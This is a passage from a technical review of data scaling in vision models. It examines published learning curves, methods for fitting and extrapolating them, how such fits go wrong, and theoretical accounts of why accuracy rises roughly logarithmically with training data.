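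Newer methods can make use of more images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models of one to seven billion parameters on two billion web images. They used DINOv2, a method in which one copy of a model learns to match another copy's output for different views of the same picture. They then connected each frozen model to a language model and tested the pair on 16 sets of questions about images. The average score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. CLIP models trained on the same images mostly stopped improving beyond three billion parameters, and models pre-trained on ImageNet did not show this rise with size.

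Adding data improved results less consistently. Fan and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model on between one billion and eight billion image presentations, with compute growing in proportion. Scores on questions that need outside knowledge and on questions about visual detail levelled off at two billion presentations, and scores on general questions levelled off at four billion. Only scores on reading text and charts kept improving. But the collection held two billion different images, so every presentation after the first two billion was a repeat. Two of the three plateaus began at that point, and the experiment can't show whether eight billion different images would have delayed the plateaus.

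*Let ViT Speak* (2026) has a similar curve and a similar difficulty. Its model learned to generate captions from a collection of about a billion images. Scores rose steeply between one and four billion image presentations and more slowly up to eight billion. By the end, scores for captioning and for answering questions about images had almost stopped rising.

*VIVAS* (2026), by contrast, reports no early saturation over 2.4 trillion tokens, the small units into which such models divide text and images. The average score over 27 benchmarks rose from 43% to more than 74%. However, these scores come from one model at different points in its training, and the mix of data changed between stages. They are good evidence that long training on a large and varied collection keeps improving performance, but they don't show how much a larger collection would help at a fixed amount of training.

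*DINOv3* (2025) describes the best-known recent model in this family. The model and its dataset are about ten times larger than earlier self-supervised ones. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the main model has seven billion parameters and trained on 1.689 billion curated Instagram images. It shows that self-supervised training works at this scale, which was in doubt in 2019. But forecasters can't use it to estimate how performance changes with the amount of data, because the paper's published comparison of training data tests curated images against raw ones and does not vary the number of images.

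Since then, some developers have moved to smaller collections. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 161 million images that its developers selected from two billion. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) found that more unique images do not always help when the training budget is fixed, which is what the top row of the L/16 table would suggest.

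### Satellite images

In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation MITRE assembled a million full satellite scenes, containing more than a quadrillion pixels, equivalent to about four billion small square tiles. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters to fill in hidden patches, using six dataset sizes and keeping the settings and number of steps the same for each.

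They report that the loss follows a power law between 5,000 and one million scenes, with an exponent of 0.03. At that rate, ten times as many scenes would reduce the loss by less than 7%, and halving it would take about ten billion times as many.

The evidence for this law is thin. Three of the six runs got stuck at a high loss early in training, and the team left them out of the fit. The line accounts for 94% of the variation in the remaining three points but only 18% in all six. A straight line has two adjustable constants, so it will pass close to most sets of three steadily falling points. The method may also understate the exponent, because the team fitted a straight line to the logarithms of loss and data, which is correct only if the floor for the loss is zero. Their own formula allows for a higher floor.

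In a separate experiment, models with 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters reached almost the same loss. Wickrema and colleagues took this as a sign that data, not model size, was the limit, but acknowledged that the larger models may have needed longer training. They did not test the models on practical tasks such as finding buildings, so nobody yet knows how much the change in loss would affect accuracy.

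### Where the line held and where it bent

| Study | Range of data | Shape | Compute fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | 3.5 million to 3.5 billion images | Near-straight on a logarithmic axis; bends at ceilings and above 1 billion | No |
| *Scaling Vision Transformers*, L/16 | 30 million to 3 billion images | 7.3, then 2.9, then 1.0 points per tenfold increase | No; best training length for each size |
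| Abnar and colleagues | 6 to 303 million images | Levels off at a different score for each task | No |
| Cherti and colleagues | 80 million to 2 billion pairs | Power law in compute; gains from data appear only with enough training | Within each of three training lengths |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 100 billion pairs | Nearly flat on ImageNet after 10 billion; straight on Dollar Street | Yes |
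| Fan and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion presentations of 2 billion images | Most scores level off at 2 to 4 billion; text and charts keep rising | No |
| *Let ViT Speak* | 1 to 8 billion presentations | Steep to 4 billion, then flatter | No |
| *VIVAS* | Up to 2.4 trillion tokens | Still rising, within one training run | No |
| Wickrema and colleagues | 5,000 to 1 million satellite scenes | Power law with exponent 0.03, from three of six runs | Yes |

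Model size explains the clearest plateaus, those of small models such as Ti/16. It is a weaker explanation for the results at 100 billion pairs, because the same model that had nearly stopped improving on ImageNet was still improving on Dollar Street. Gains at that scale depend on the test, particularly on how much of the material it covers was already in the smaller collection. In the self-supervised experiments, the most likely cause is the data, since the supply of new images ran out within the range of the graph. The bend above one billion Instagram photographs remains unexplained. A larger model might have straightened it, but the team trained its two largest models only on the 940-million set.

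The choice of test matters as much to a forecast as the number of images. L/16's slope on ImageNet fell from about seven points per tenfold increase to about one within a hundredfold increase in images, so a forecast based on the early slope would have been far too high. Applying the late slope to every visual ability would have underestimated some gains, since the score on Dollar Street rose more than five points from a tenfold increase that added less than one on ImageNet.

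## Fitting a curve and extending it beyond the data

The L/16 scores in *Scaling Vision Transformers* can be used to test a forecast against a known result. The model's best ImageNet accuracy was 72.2% with 30 million images, 79.5% with 300 million and 81.0% with a billion. A forecaster can fit a formula to those three scores, predict the accuracy at three billion images, and compare the prediction with the 81.5% that Google's researchers measured.

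The forecaster must first choose a score, preferably before seeing which one gives the neatest line, and then one or more candidate formulas. Fitting a formula means finding the constants that bring it closest to the measurements, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences. The first fit should use only the smaller dataset sizes, so that the largest can be used to test its predictions. The forecaster then fits the formula again with all the sizes before extending the curve. A published forecast should give the error on the held-out sizes and a range of predictions rather than a single line.

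Here are the results for the three formulas introduced earlier. The last column extends the same fits by another factor of ten, where there are no scores to check them against.

| Formula fitted to the first three sizes | Accuracy predicted at 3 billion | Difference from the measured 81.5 | Accuracy predicted at 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 84.5 | +3.0 | 90.5 |
| Power law | 83.6 | +2.1 | 87.3 |
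| Power law that levels off | 81.8 | +0.3 | 82.5 |

The formula that levels off predicts the held-out score much better than the other two, so a forecaster who had compared all three would have good reason to favour the bottom of the range at 30 billion. The evidence is still weak, because it is a single score only three times beyond the fitted data, and L/16's unfinished training on the larger sets may have flattened the curve. The formula's close fit to the three earlier scores is no evidence in its favour, because a formula with three constants can pass exactly through any three scores of this shape.

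The fitted ceiling is 82.8%, but Google's 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on the same test. The fitted value is therefore at best the ceiling for L/16 under that training recipe, not for the test itself.

### Why a logarithm can pass for a power law

Suppose the error starts at E0 and the data then grows by a factor r. Under a power law with exponent α, the new error is

E = E0·r^(−α) = E0·e^(−α·ln r)

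where ln is the natural logarithm. For a small number z, e^(−z) is close to 1 − z, and the largest part left out is z²/2. Putting α·ln r in place of z gives

E ≈ E0·(1 − α·ln r)

This is logarithmic scaling, with a slope b of about 2.3·α·E0 points per tenfold increase in data. The approximation holds while α·ln r is small, so when the exponent α is small, the two formulas can be hard to tell apart over a wide range of data.

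With an exponent of 0.05 and a starting error of 50%, the slope is 5.8 points per tenfold increase in data, not far from the 4.9 within JFT-300M.

| Data multiplied by | Error under the power law | Error under the logarithmic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42.2% | 41.5% |
| 1,000 | 35.4% | 32.7% |
| 1 million | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| About 500 million | 18.4% | 0% |

The 2017 experiment covered a thirty-fold range of training data, and at the end of that range the two curves are 0.7 points apart. The logarithmic curve reaches zero error at about 5×10^8 times the starting data and gives impossible negative errors beyond that.

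An experimenter would see a gap smaller than 0.7 points. The approximation matches the power law's slope only at the start, but someone fitting a logarithm to real measurements would adjust its slope to the whole range. A logarithm drawn through both ends of the thirty-fold range differs from the power law by at most 0.17 points in between. Extended to a million-fold increase, that logarithm still gives 18.2% error, about seven points too low.

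The same exercise with an exponent of 0.35, the highest that Hestness and colleagues usually found, leaves a gap of about five points in the middle of the range, which a careful experiment would detect. The 2017 measurements look logarithmic partly because error was falling slowly.

### Ceilings and floors

The floor is usually unknown, so it is hard to check whether a fitted curve estimates it correctly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) avoided this problem in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* by constructing a task with a known floor. They drew random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, divided them into two classes with a flat cut through the centre, and flipped each label with a probability of 20%. No classifier can get below 20% error on such labels, however much data it has.

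As the training set grew, the error passed through three stages. At first the classifier did little better than guessing. It then improved quickly, but not yet along a power law. In the last stage, the amount by which the error exceeded 20% followed a power law. The usual formula with a floor extrapolated well when all the fitted points came from the last stage, and poorly otherwise. Real learning curves may start in an earlier stage, so a forecaster sometimes has to discard the results from the smallest datasets before fitting.

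Part of ImageNet's error floor comes from wrong labels, and part from ambiguous photographs for which the test accepts only one answer. If a photograph shows a keyboard on a desk, the test may mark either answer wrong. *How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) mentions mislabelled examples in either the training or the validation set as a reason why error stops falling. A wrong label in the test set makes a correct answer count as an error however well the model has learned, but a model can overcome many wrong labels in its training set. Models trained on JFT-300M kept improving even though a fifth of its labels were wrong.

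When Mahajan and colleagues reviewed their best model's answers, its ImageNet score rose by five points, which means that about a third of its recorded mistakes were acceptable answers. The ceiling could still be above 95%, because with more data a model might learn which of two acceptable labels ImageNet's annotators tended to choose, and gain points without getting any better at recognizing images.

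Uncertainty about the floor affects the forecast far more than the fit. All four curves below start at 50% error and fall to 42.2% after a thirty-fold increase in data.

| Curve | Exponent | Error at 5.5 times the data | Error at a million times | Data needed for 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | none | 46.1% | 18.2% | 6,000 times |
| Power law, no floor | 0.05 | 45.9% | 25.1% | 27,000 times |
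| Power law, floor of 20% | 0.089 | 45.8% | 28.8% | 240,000 times |
| Power law, floor of 30% | 0.146 | 45.6% | 32.7% | Never reached |

Curves with different error floors that pass through the same two points differ by at most half a percentage point in the middle of the measured range. But their estimates of the data needed to reach 30% error differ widely. The lowest is 6,000 times the starting amount, and at the other extreme no amount of data is enough. The exponent also rises with the floor, because a curve with less error left to remove has to remove it faster to pass through the same points. A large exponent alone therefore doesn't show that progress will continue for long.

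### Testing formulas on data they have not seen

The logarithm has done better in such tests than its impossible long-run behaviour would suggest. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, compared it with a power law and two formulas that level off, one based on the arctangent and one they call the algebraic root. Each formula had three constants. The team tried them on classification, object detection and segmentation, fitting each one to a small part of a dataset and using it to predict the scores on larger parts. These are the typical errors on ImageNet, in points of accuracy:

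| Share of ImageNet used for the fit | Logarithm | Power law | Arctangent | Algebraic root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 60.1 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The logarithm had a lower average error than the power law in 20 of 21 comparisons across the tasks and shares tested, though the margin was often smaller than the variation between runs. One possible reason is that this power law describes the score rather than the error, and its formula doesn't force it to level off. When the fitted exponent is positive, the power law has no upper limit, like the logarithm, but climbs faster.

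The arctangent predicted accuracy best on every classification dataset, but it was bad at estimating how much data a developer should collect, which is what Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know. A model needed about 900,000 ImageNet images to reach 67% accuracy. The arctangent, fitted to the first 10% of the images, gave an estimate of about 4.5 million. When a curve is nearly flat, a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a huge error in the estimated amount of data.

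The other three formulas usually underestimated how much data was needed. When the team fitted the logarithm to 10% of ImageNet and collected data only once, the estimate was as low as 47% of what the target required. Collecting in up to five rounds, with a new fit after each, raised that worst case to 90%. A company gathering driving footage can refit the curve as it collects, but a forecaster looking a decade ahead has to wait for somebody else to train the next model.

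The team also tried adding a safety margin to the target score, tuned on a dataset of 50,000 images. Over five rounds of data collection, this usually led to collecting between one and two times the necessary data. In a single round it could fail badly, and on one segmentation task the estimate from the logarithmic curve with its margin was at least 27 times too high.

The paper's best advice for forecasters is to fit several formulas and report the highest and lowest estimates. With eight formulas, that range contained the amount of data actually needed more than 80% of the time in image classification. For locating objects in three dimensions, it did so 88% of the time when the formulas were fitted to 10% of the data. But that range ran on average from 0.56 to 31.1 times the right amount, and a narrower one would often have been wrong.

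These experiments varied the labelled data for the task itself, whereas the 2017 curve concerns pre-training data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came closer to that case by pre-training a vision transformer on JFT-300M and measuring its ImageNet error with ten labelled examples per category. They fitted a power law with an error floor to the results up to 500 million image presentations, then tested its predictions between one and two billion.

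Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the early results almost equally well when the other constants were adjusted to match. The best fit used 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best prediction. Halving the error above the floor takes about 18 times as many presentations with an exponent of 0.24, and under six times as many with 0.40.

They went on to propose a more flexible formula:

(E − E∞) / (E_guess − E)^s = c·x^(−α)

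E_guess is the error of random guessing, x is the number of presentations, and s is an extra constant that lets the curve start flat, as it does when a model has learned almost nothing. If s is zero, the formula becomes the power law with a floor. On 72 image-classification tasks, the formula with s gave the best predictions more than 70% of the time. The formulas it was compared with did not include a logarithm, and x counted repeated images as well as new ones, so the result does not directly test the 2017 claim.

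### Curves with bends in them

Broken neural scaling laws, which Caballero and other researchers proposed in 2023, replace the power law's single straight line on two logarithmic axes with several straight stretches joined by smooth bends. With one bend the formula is

E = E∞ + k·D^(−α₀)·(1 + (D^α₁/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f)

When D^α₁ is well below d, the large bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is α₀. When D^α₁ is well above d, the exponent is α₀ + α₁ if f is positive and α₀ − α₁ if f is negative. The magnitude of f determines how gradual the bend is. The formula can fit the L/16 scores or the flattening above a billion Instagram photographs, but it has six constants to estimate, and the 2017 experiment used only four dataset sizes.

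Its successor, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), fits one formula to results in which the number of images, the length of training and sometimes the model size all vary. The formula has separate terms for a shortage of any one of these and for overfitting, so it can represent a model that gets worse with more training, as L/16 did after 500 epochs on 30 million images.

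The new formula gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 vision tasks. On ImageNet, with all three quantities varying, its predictions of the error rate were typically off by about 2% of the actual value. A formula that other researchers had designed for language models trained on repeated text was off by more than 25%. The only other competitors in the vision tests were three simplified versions of the new formula, which were best on the other nine tasks. The comparison is therefore convincing evidence that the added terms help, but it gives little indication of how well a simple logarithm would do on the same data.

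Even with the extra flexibility, the formula cannot predict a bend far beyond the fitted data. Caballero and colleagues tested this with an artificial puzzle in which a model must discover which four of 40 binary digits determine the answer. The model makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. Even in a simulation without noise, their formula predicted the scores beyond a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

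All of these tests extrapolate over fairly short distances. In their image tests, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues generally fitted the first half of each curve and predicted the second, a doubling at most. Mahmood's team extrapolated up to tenfold, and the 2026 paper shows an extension of about tenfold in several quantities at once on the digit puzzle. A formula that has predicted accurately across one tenfold increase has passed a useful test, but a ten-point gain at a slope of 3 takes more than three tenfold increases. A forecast over that distance assumes that the formula continues to hold, which nobody has checked.

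### How fits go wrong

Many published curves can't be checked. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, mostly about language models. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 supplied analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Papers that reported the number of points behind a fit used from four to several hundred, usually fewer than 50. The survey also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted law can safely be extrapolated.

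The missing details can change the answer. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a language model made ten times larger should be trained on about 5.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the model Chinchilla, put the figure at about ten. Li and colleagues describe how a later team reproduced both results by changing a few choices, including how the learning rate changes during training and which parameters count towards the model's size. The two original groups had drawn general laws from different experiments, and neither had made an arithmetical error.

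Margins of error can also mislead, as they did in the Chinchilla paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the paper's data from its published graphs and found that one of its three fits did not match the data well. The confidence intervals reported for that fit were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. Intervals normally shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so these were about 35 times too narrow. Refitting to the reconstructed data gave results consistent with the other two methods.

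Modest measurement errors alone can change an extrapolation a lot. In the example with an exponent of 0.05, suppose the second reading of 42.2% is wrong by half a point. The data needed to reach 30% error then changes from 27,000 times the starting amount to 14,000 if the true figure is lower, or nearly 60,000 if it is higher. That fourfold range assumes that the power law is exactly right and has no floor. Repeating each training run would show how large such errors are, but few teams can afford to do this at the largest sizes, which matter most.

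Some users of scaling laws can tolerate this. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes these laws as mainly about how to divide scarce compute between model size and data. A developer making that choice needs to know which of two plans is better, so an error that affects both equally does no harm. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024), which uses results from 485 published models to study how best to estimate scaling laws, also presents fitted curves as a way to compare training decisions with little compute. Forecasting a date involves no such comparison, so errors in the curve don't cancel out.

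The reliability of an extrapolation also depends on the downstream task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as pre-training loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, rose and fell, or jumped after a long flat stretch.

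The remaining 61% includes cases where performance jumped suddenly, so models improved on some of those too. These percentages are not estimates for vision, although Abnar and colleagues found a related problem on some image tasks, where performance levelled off early. How easily the pattern changed is a bigger concern for forecasting. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used some of the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, there was no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues conclude that investigators must verify a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it.

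### Checking a published fit

Li and colleagues offer a checklist for researchers, covering the formula, the training runs, the collection of results and the fitting method. Someone reading a forecast needs a slightly different one:

1. Find out what is on each axis. Check whether the horizontal axis counts unique images, presentations or compute, and whether the vertical axis shows accuracy, error or loss.
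2. Look for anything else that grew with the data, such as training time or model size. If it did, the slope belongs to the combination.
3. Count the dataset sizes and compare them with the number of constants in the formula. Three constants fitted to four sizes leave almost nothing to test the formula with.
4. Ask whether the authors held out the largest sizes, and how large the error was there. A close fit to the points used for fitting is a much weaker recommendation.
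5. See which other formulas they tried. For a vision score the list should include a logarithm and a power law with a floor.
6. Ask where the floor came from. If the authors estimated it from the curve, look for a larger model or a better recipe that has already beaten it. If they left it out, try a plausible one and see how far the forecast moves.
7. Compare the length of the extrapolation with the longest one that has been tested on the same kind of task.
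8. Turn the margin of error in the score into a margin in the data. If a forecast gives the required data as a single number, work out what half a point either way would do to it.
9. Check whether the measured scores are available. With four or five numbers from a table, a reader can repeat most of these checks in an afternoon.

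## Why returns to data might be logarithmic

Knowing why performance rises logarithmically with data would make an extrapolation easier to trust and show what could end the trend. Most proposed explanations start from the fact that some things are much rarer, or much harder to learn, than others.

### Rare concepts

Suppose an image collection covers K concepts, ranked from the most common to the rarest, and the share of images showing the concept at rank k is proportional to 1/k. The hundredth concept is then a hundredth as common as the first. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and word frequencies in ordinary text follow it closely. Suppose also that each image shows one concept, and that the model always recognizes a concept once it has trained on n examples of it but never does before then.

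The shares have to add up to 1, so the share of concept k is

p_k = 1/(k·H_K)

where H_K is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or roughly ln K + 0.58. A collection of D images has about D/(k·H_K) examples of concept k. The model has learned every concept for which this number is at least n, which means every rank up to

m = D/(n·H_K)

The number of concepts learned therefore grows in proportion to D. If concepts are as common in the test as in training, accuracy is the total share of the learned concepts:

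A = H_m/H_K ≈ (ln m + 0.58)/(ln K + 0.58)

Since m is proportional to D, accuracy rises with the logarithm of D until the model has learned all K concepts. This happens because concepts 101 to 1,000 account for about as many images as concepts 1,001 to 10,000, but learning the rarer group takes ten times as much data.

With 100,000 concepts and 100 examples needed for each, the formula gives these figures:

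| Training images | Concepts learned | Accuracy, weighted by frequency | Accuracy, all concepts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 100 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 million | 1,000 | 62% | 1% |
| 12 million | 10,000 | 81% | 10% |
| 120 million | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns describe the same models. Under equal weighting, accuracy rises linearly with D, so whether the returns look logarithmic depends on the score. This is a problem for the rare-concept account, because ImageNet has the same number of test images for each category and mAP weights every category equally. The account can still apply to these benchmarks if the "concepts" are smaller visual features that many categories share.

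The slope in this example is also too steep, with accuracy rising 19 points per tenfold increase in data, compared with 4.9 within JFT-300M. Lowering the slope to 4.9 would take a list of about 10^20 concepts. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the mismatch suggests that real models do not learn in such clean steps, or that there is far more to learn than a list of object names.

If frequencies fall faster, as c/k^s with s above 1, the same steps give a power law. The model learns every rank up to m = (c·D/n)^(1/s). Its error is the total share of the remaining concepts, which is about c·m^(−(s−1))/(s−1), and so

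E ∝ D^(−(s−1)/s)

Values of s between about 1.08 and 1.54 give exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, the range that Hestness and colleagues usually found. As s approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived this exponent for a learner that simply memorises and needs one example of each item. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the result to learners that need several examples and to "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill. They tested it on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies fell with s = 1.4. Their networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponent of 0.29. Novikov points out that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently reached the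 same formula.

The account stops holding when the list runs out, and with frequencies of exactly 1/k the list must be finite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. When Hutter applied the memorising learner to the words of a book, the error roughly followed a power law at first and then fell faster, because the text contained a limited number of different words. The account also leaves out generalisation, so learning about wolves doesn't help with foxes. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling. Data with other structure can produce curves of other shapes. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), data built from hidden layers of rules gives an S-shaped curve.

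Zipf's law can even produce a logarithm without new data. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. With a vocabulary of d words, gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting parameters step by step, needs about d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the excess error to a fraction ε of its starting value. Rearranged, this is

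ε ≈ 1 − ln t/ln d

where t is the number of steps, so error falls in a straight line with the logarithm of training time. In the 2017 experiment the number of steps grew with the number of images, so an effect like this could account for part of that line. It would depend on the training method, however. A method that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step needed only about √d steps to reach a small error.

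### Testing the account on image-text models

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined whether the frequency of concepts in training data governs what models learn. They studied ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, using 4,029 concepts from 27 tests. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which both the picture and the caption contained it. They grouped concepts of similar frequency and plotted each group's average performance. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency for classification, retrieval and image generation.

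Models might do well on common concepts merely because a large collection contains near-copies of the test images. To check, the team removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. Models trained on the rest were substantially less accurate, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts.

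These results support the link with frequency but not the sharp threshold. If every concept needed the same n examples, accuracy would jump at a single frequency, but the averages climb gradually over several orders of magnitude. That gradual climb could explain the logarithm more directly. Suppose accuracy on a concept with f examples is a + b·log10(f). Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind multiplies every f by ten, which adds b points to accuracy on every concept and therefore to any average of them. This argument doesn't need frequencies to follow 1/k, and it works for benchmarks that weight categories equally. It fails once accuracy on the tested concepts is near its maximum, which should happen first on tests of common things. This fits the results at 100 billion pairs, where accuracy flattened on ImageNet but not on Dollar Street.

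The weak step in this argument is inferring the effect of dataset size from the effect of concept frequency. Udandarao and colleagues compared different concepts within one collection, not the same concept in collections of different sizes, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. Their "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with similar species. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Larger models narrowed the gap, so the number of examples can't be the only limit.

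*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that across ImageNet categories, a category's frequency correlates only weakly with CLIP's accuracy on it, and that CLIP does well on some rare categories. This is compatible with the earlier finding of a straight line through group averages, because averaging removes the scatter between individual concepts.

Combinations of concepts matter too. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extended Udandarao's method to objects that the model had seen separately but never together, and found that frequency still predicted performance. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), CLIP's accuracy on synthetic images had a correlation of 0.99 with how much more often than chance their concepts had appeared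 together in training. A model may therefore recognize a concept when it appears with its usual companions but miss it when it appears with others. Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs, so a model may take much longer to run out of things to learn than a count of object names suggests.

### Problems of very different difficulty

Concepts may also differ in how many examples they need. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a general argument from such differences in essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His "law of logarithmic returns" concerns areas with many different problems, such as a research field. It assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that a problem's value doesn't depend on its difficulty, and that no single problem is far more valuable than the rest.

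If each tenfold band of difficulty contains about as many problems as the last, and people solve the easiest problems first, each band yields about the same benefit but takes ten times as much effort. Total benefit then rises with the logarithm of effort. The order of work makes little difference. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the one before, and people work on all of them in parallel. An extra unit of effort after 1,000 units yields about a quarter as much benefit as one after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

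For a vision model, the difficulty of a test question is the amount of training data needed to answer it, and accuracy is the share of questions that need less than the training set size, D. Accuracy grows logarithmically with D if each tenfold range of required data contains the same share of the questions. This can happen when frequencies follow 1/k and the threshold is fixed, or when thresholds are spread evenly across the tenfold ranges. If each range instead contains a constant fraction of the share in the previous one, the result is a power law.

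Under this version, a forecaster needs to know how many of the remaining questions lie within the next one or two bands. Nobody has measured that directly. Cotton-Barratt relies on indirect evidence, such as Nicholas Rescher's 1978 observation that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower.

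### The nearest example

Another argument doesn't depend on a list of concepts. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained models to classify images correctly even when an adversary slightly alters them. On subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, each doubling of the data added about five percentage points to the accuracy they could guarantee against such changes. They held compute constant by training for more epochs on smaller subsets, so longer training does not explain the rise.

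They say that they don't know the cause, but offer two intuitions. Suppose the answer for a test image depends only on the few training images most similar to it. The chance that the i-th training image joins this group is proportional to 1/i, because it has to beat all the earlier ones. Going from n₁ to n₂ images therefore brings a number of useful additions proportional to

1/(n₁+1) + … + 1/n₂ ≈ ln(n₂/n₁)

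Every doubling brings the same number. Accuracy rises logarithmically if each useful addition helps equally, and more slowly if later ones help less.

The other intuition is that the distance from a new image to the most similar training image shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training images and d is the number of independent ways in which images vary. When ln n is much smaller than d, this is close to 1 − (ln n)/d, which is linear in ln n. Prach and Lampert estimated d at about 28 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ln n is 10.8 and the linear approximation is only rough.

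Their results across three datasets follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when models are close to guessing, logarithmic in the middle, and flat again near 100% accuracy. The argument probably suits this task better than it suits ordinary pre-training. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in an image. That assumption helps a great deal in ordinary classification, but here these networks did no better than plainer ones. A model that learns such general rules depends less on having seen a close match.

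### Predicting the exponent from the data

All these mechanisms can produce similar curves, and Novikov concludes that we cannot tell from the shape of a learning curve which mechanism produced it. A stronger test is to measure some property of the data and predict the exponent from it.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for text. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β), and how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as the model uses more preceding tokens, as n^(−γ). In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about P^(−1/2). The model can therefore use context only up to a length of about P^(1/(2β)). Putting that length into the formula for uncertainty gives a loss above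 the floor proportional to

P^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponents, 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, agreed well with the measured curves. The team fitted no constants to those curves. But they estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, so the method cannot yet forecast a curve before anyone trains a model. The tests covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context, and the derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach.

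The result does not directly apply to the vision curves. It predicts next-token loss on text, while the 2017 curve shows detection scores after pre-training on labeled images. The team did not test it on images. An image version would need a measure of how much information distant parts of an image carry about each other, and a way to relate loss to accuracy.

Such predictions can still be far off for images. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) used the way variation in images is spread over independent patterns to predict how fast error falls as models grow, rather than as data grows. A published figure for natural images gave a predicted exponent of about 0.05. Measuring the spread directly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, raised the prediction to 0.225. The measured exponents fell between the two, at 0.156 for one family of networks and 0.106 for another.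 Halving the error would take about 85 times the model size at 0.156 and about 700 times at 0.106, so forecasts need to account for network design even when the images are the same.

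## What counts as more data: selection, repetition and better methods

The D in the formulas above can stand for several quantities, including the number of unique images in a collection and the total number of image presentations during training. Dividing presentations by unique images gives the average number of times the model trains on each image. Two collections with the same counts can still differ in redundancy, because ten neighbouring video frames provide little more information than one. They can also differ in quality, meaning how accurate the labels are and how well the images suit the final task.

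A forecast of training costs should use the number of presentations, since compute is proportional to it for a given model. A forecast of when anyone could gather enough data should use the number of unique images of a stated kind, after removing near-duplicates. Predicting a score requires both counts, because a larger collection helped L/16 only once the model had trained for long enough.

### Seven collections at a fixed number of presentations

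*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, from October 2026, tests this trade-off on seven image collections. A team in Yerevan trained models with iBOT, a relative of the DINOv2 method described earlier. They drew random subsets of each collection, mostly between 6.25% and 75% of the full pool, and compared models trained on the same number of image presentations. To evaluate each model, they froze it and classified each test image by the most common label among the labelled images with the most similar features.

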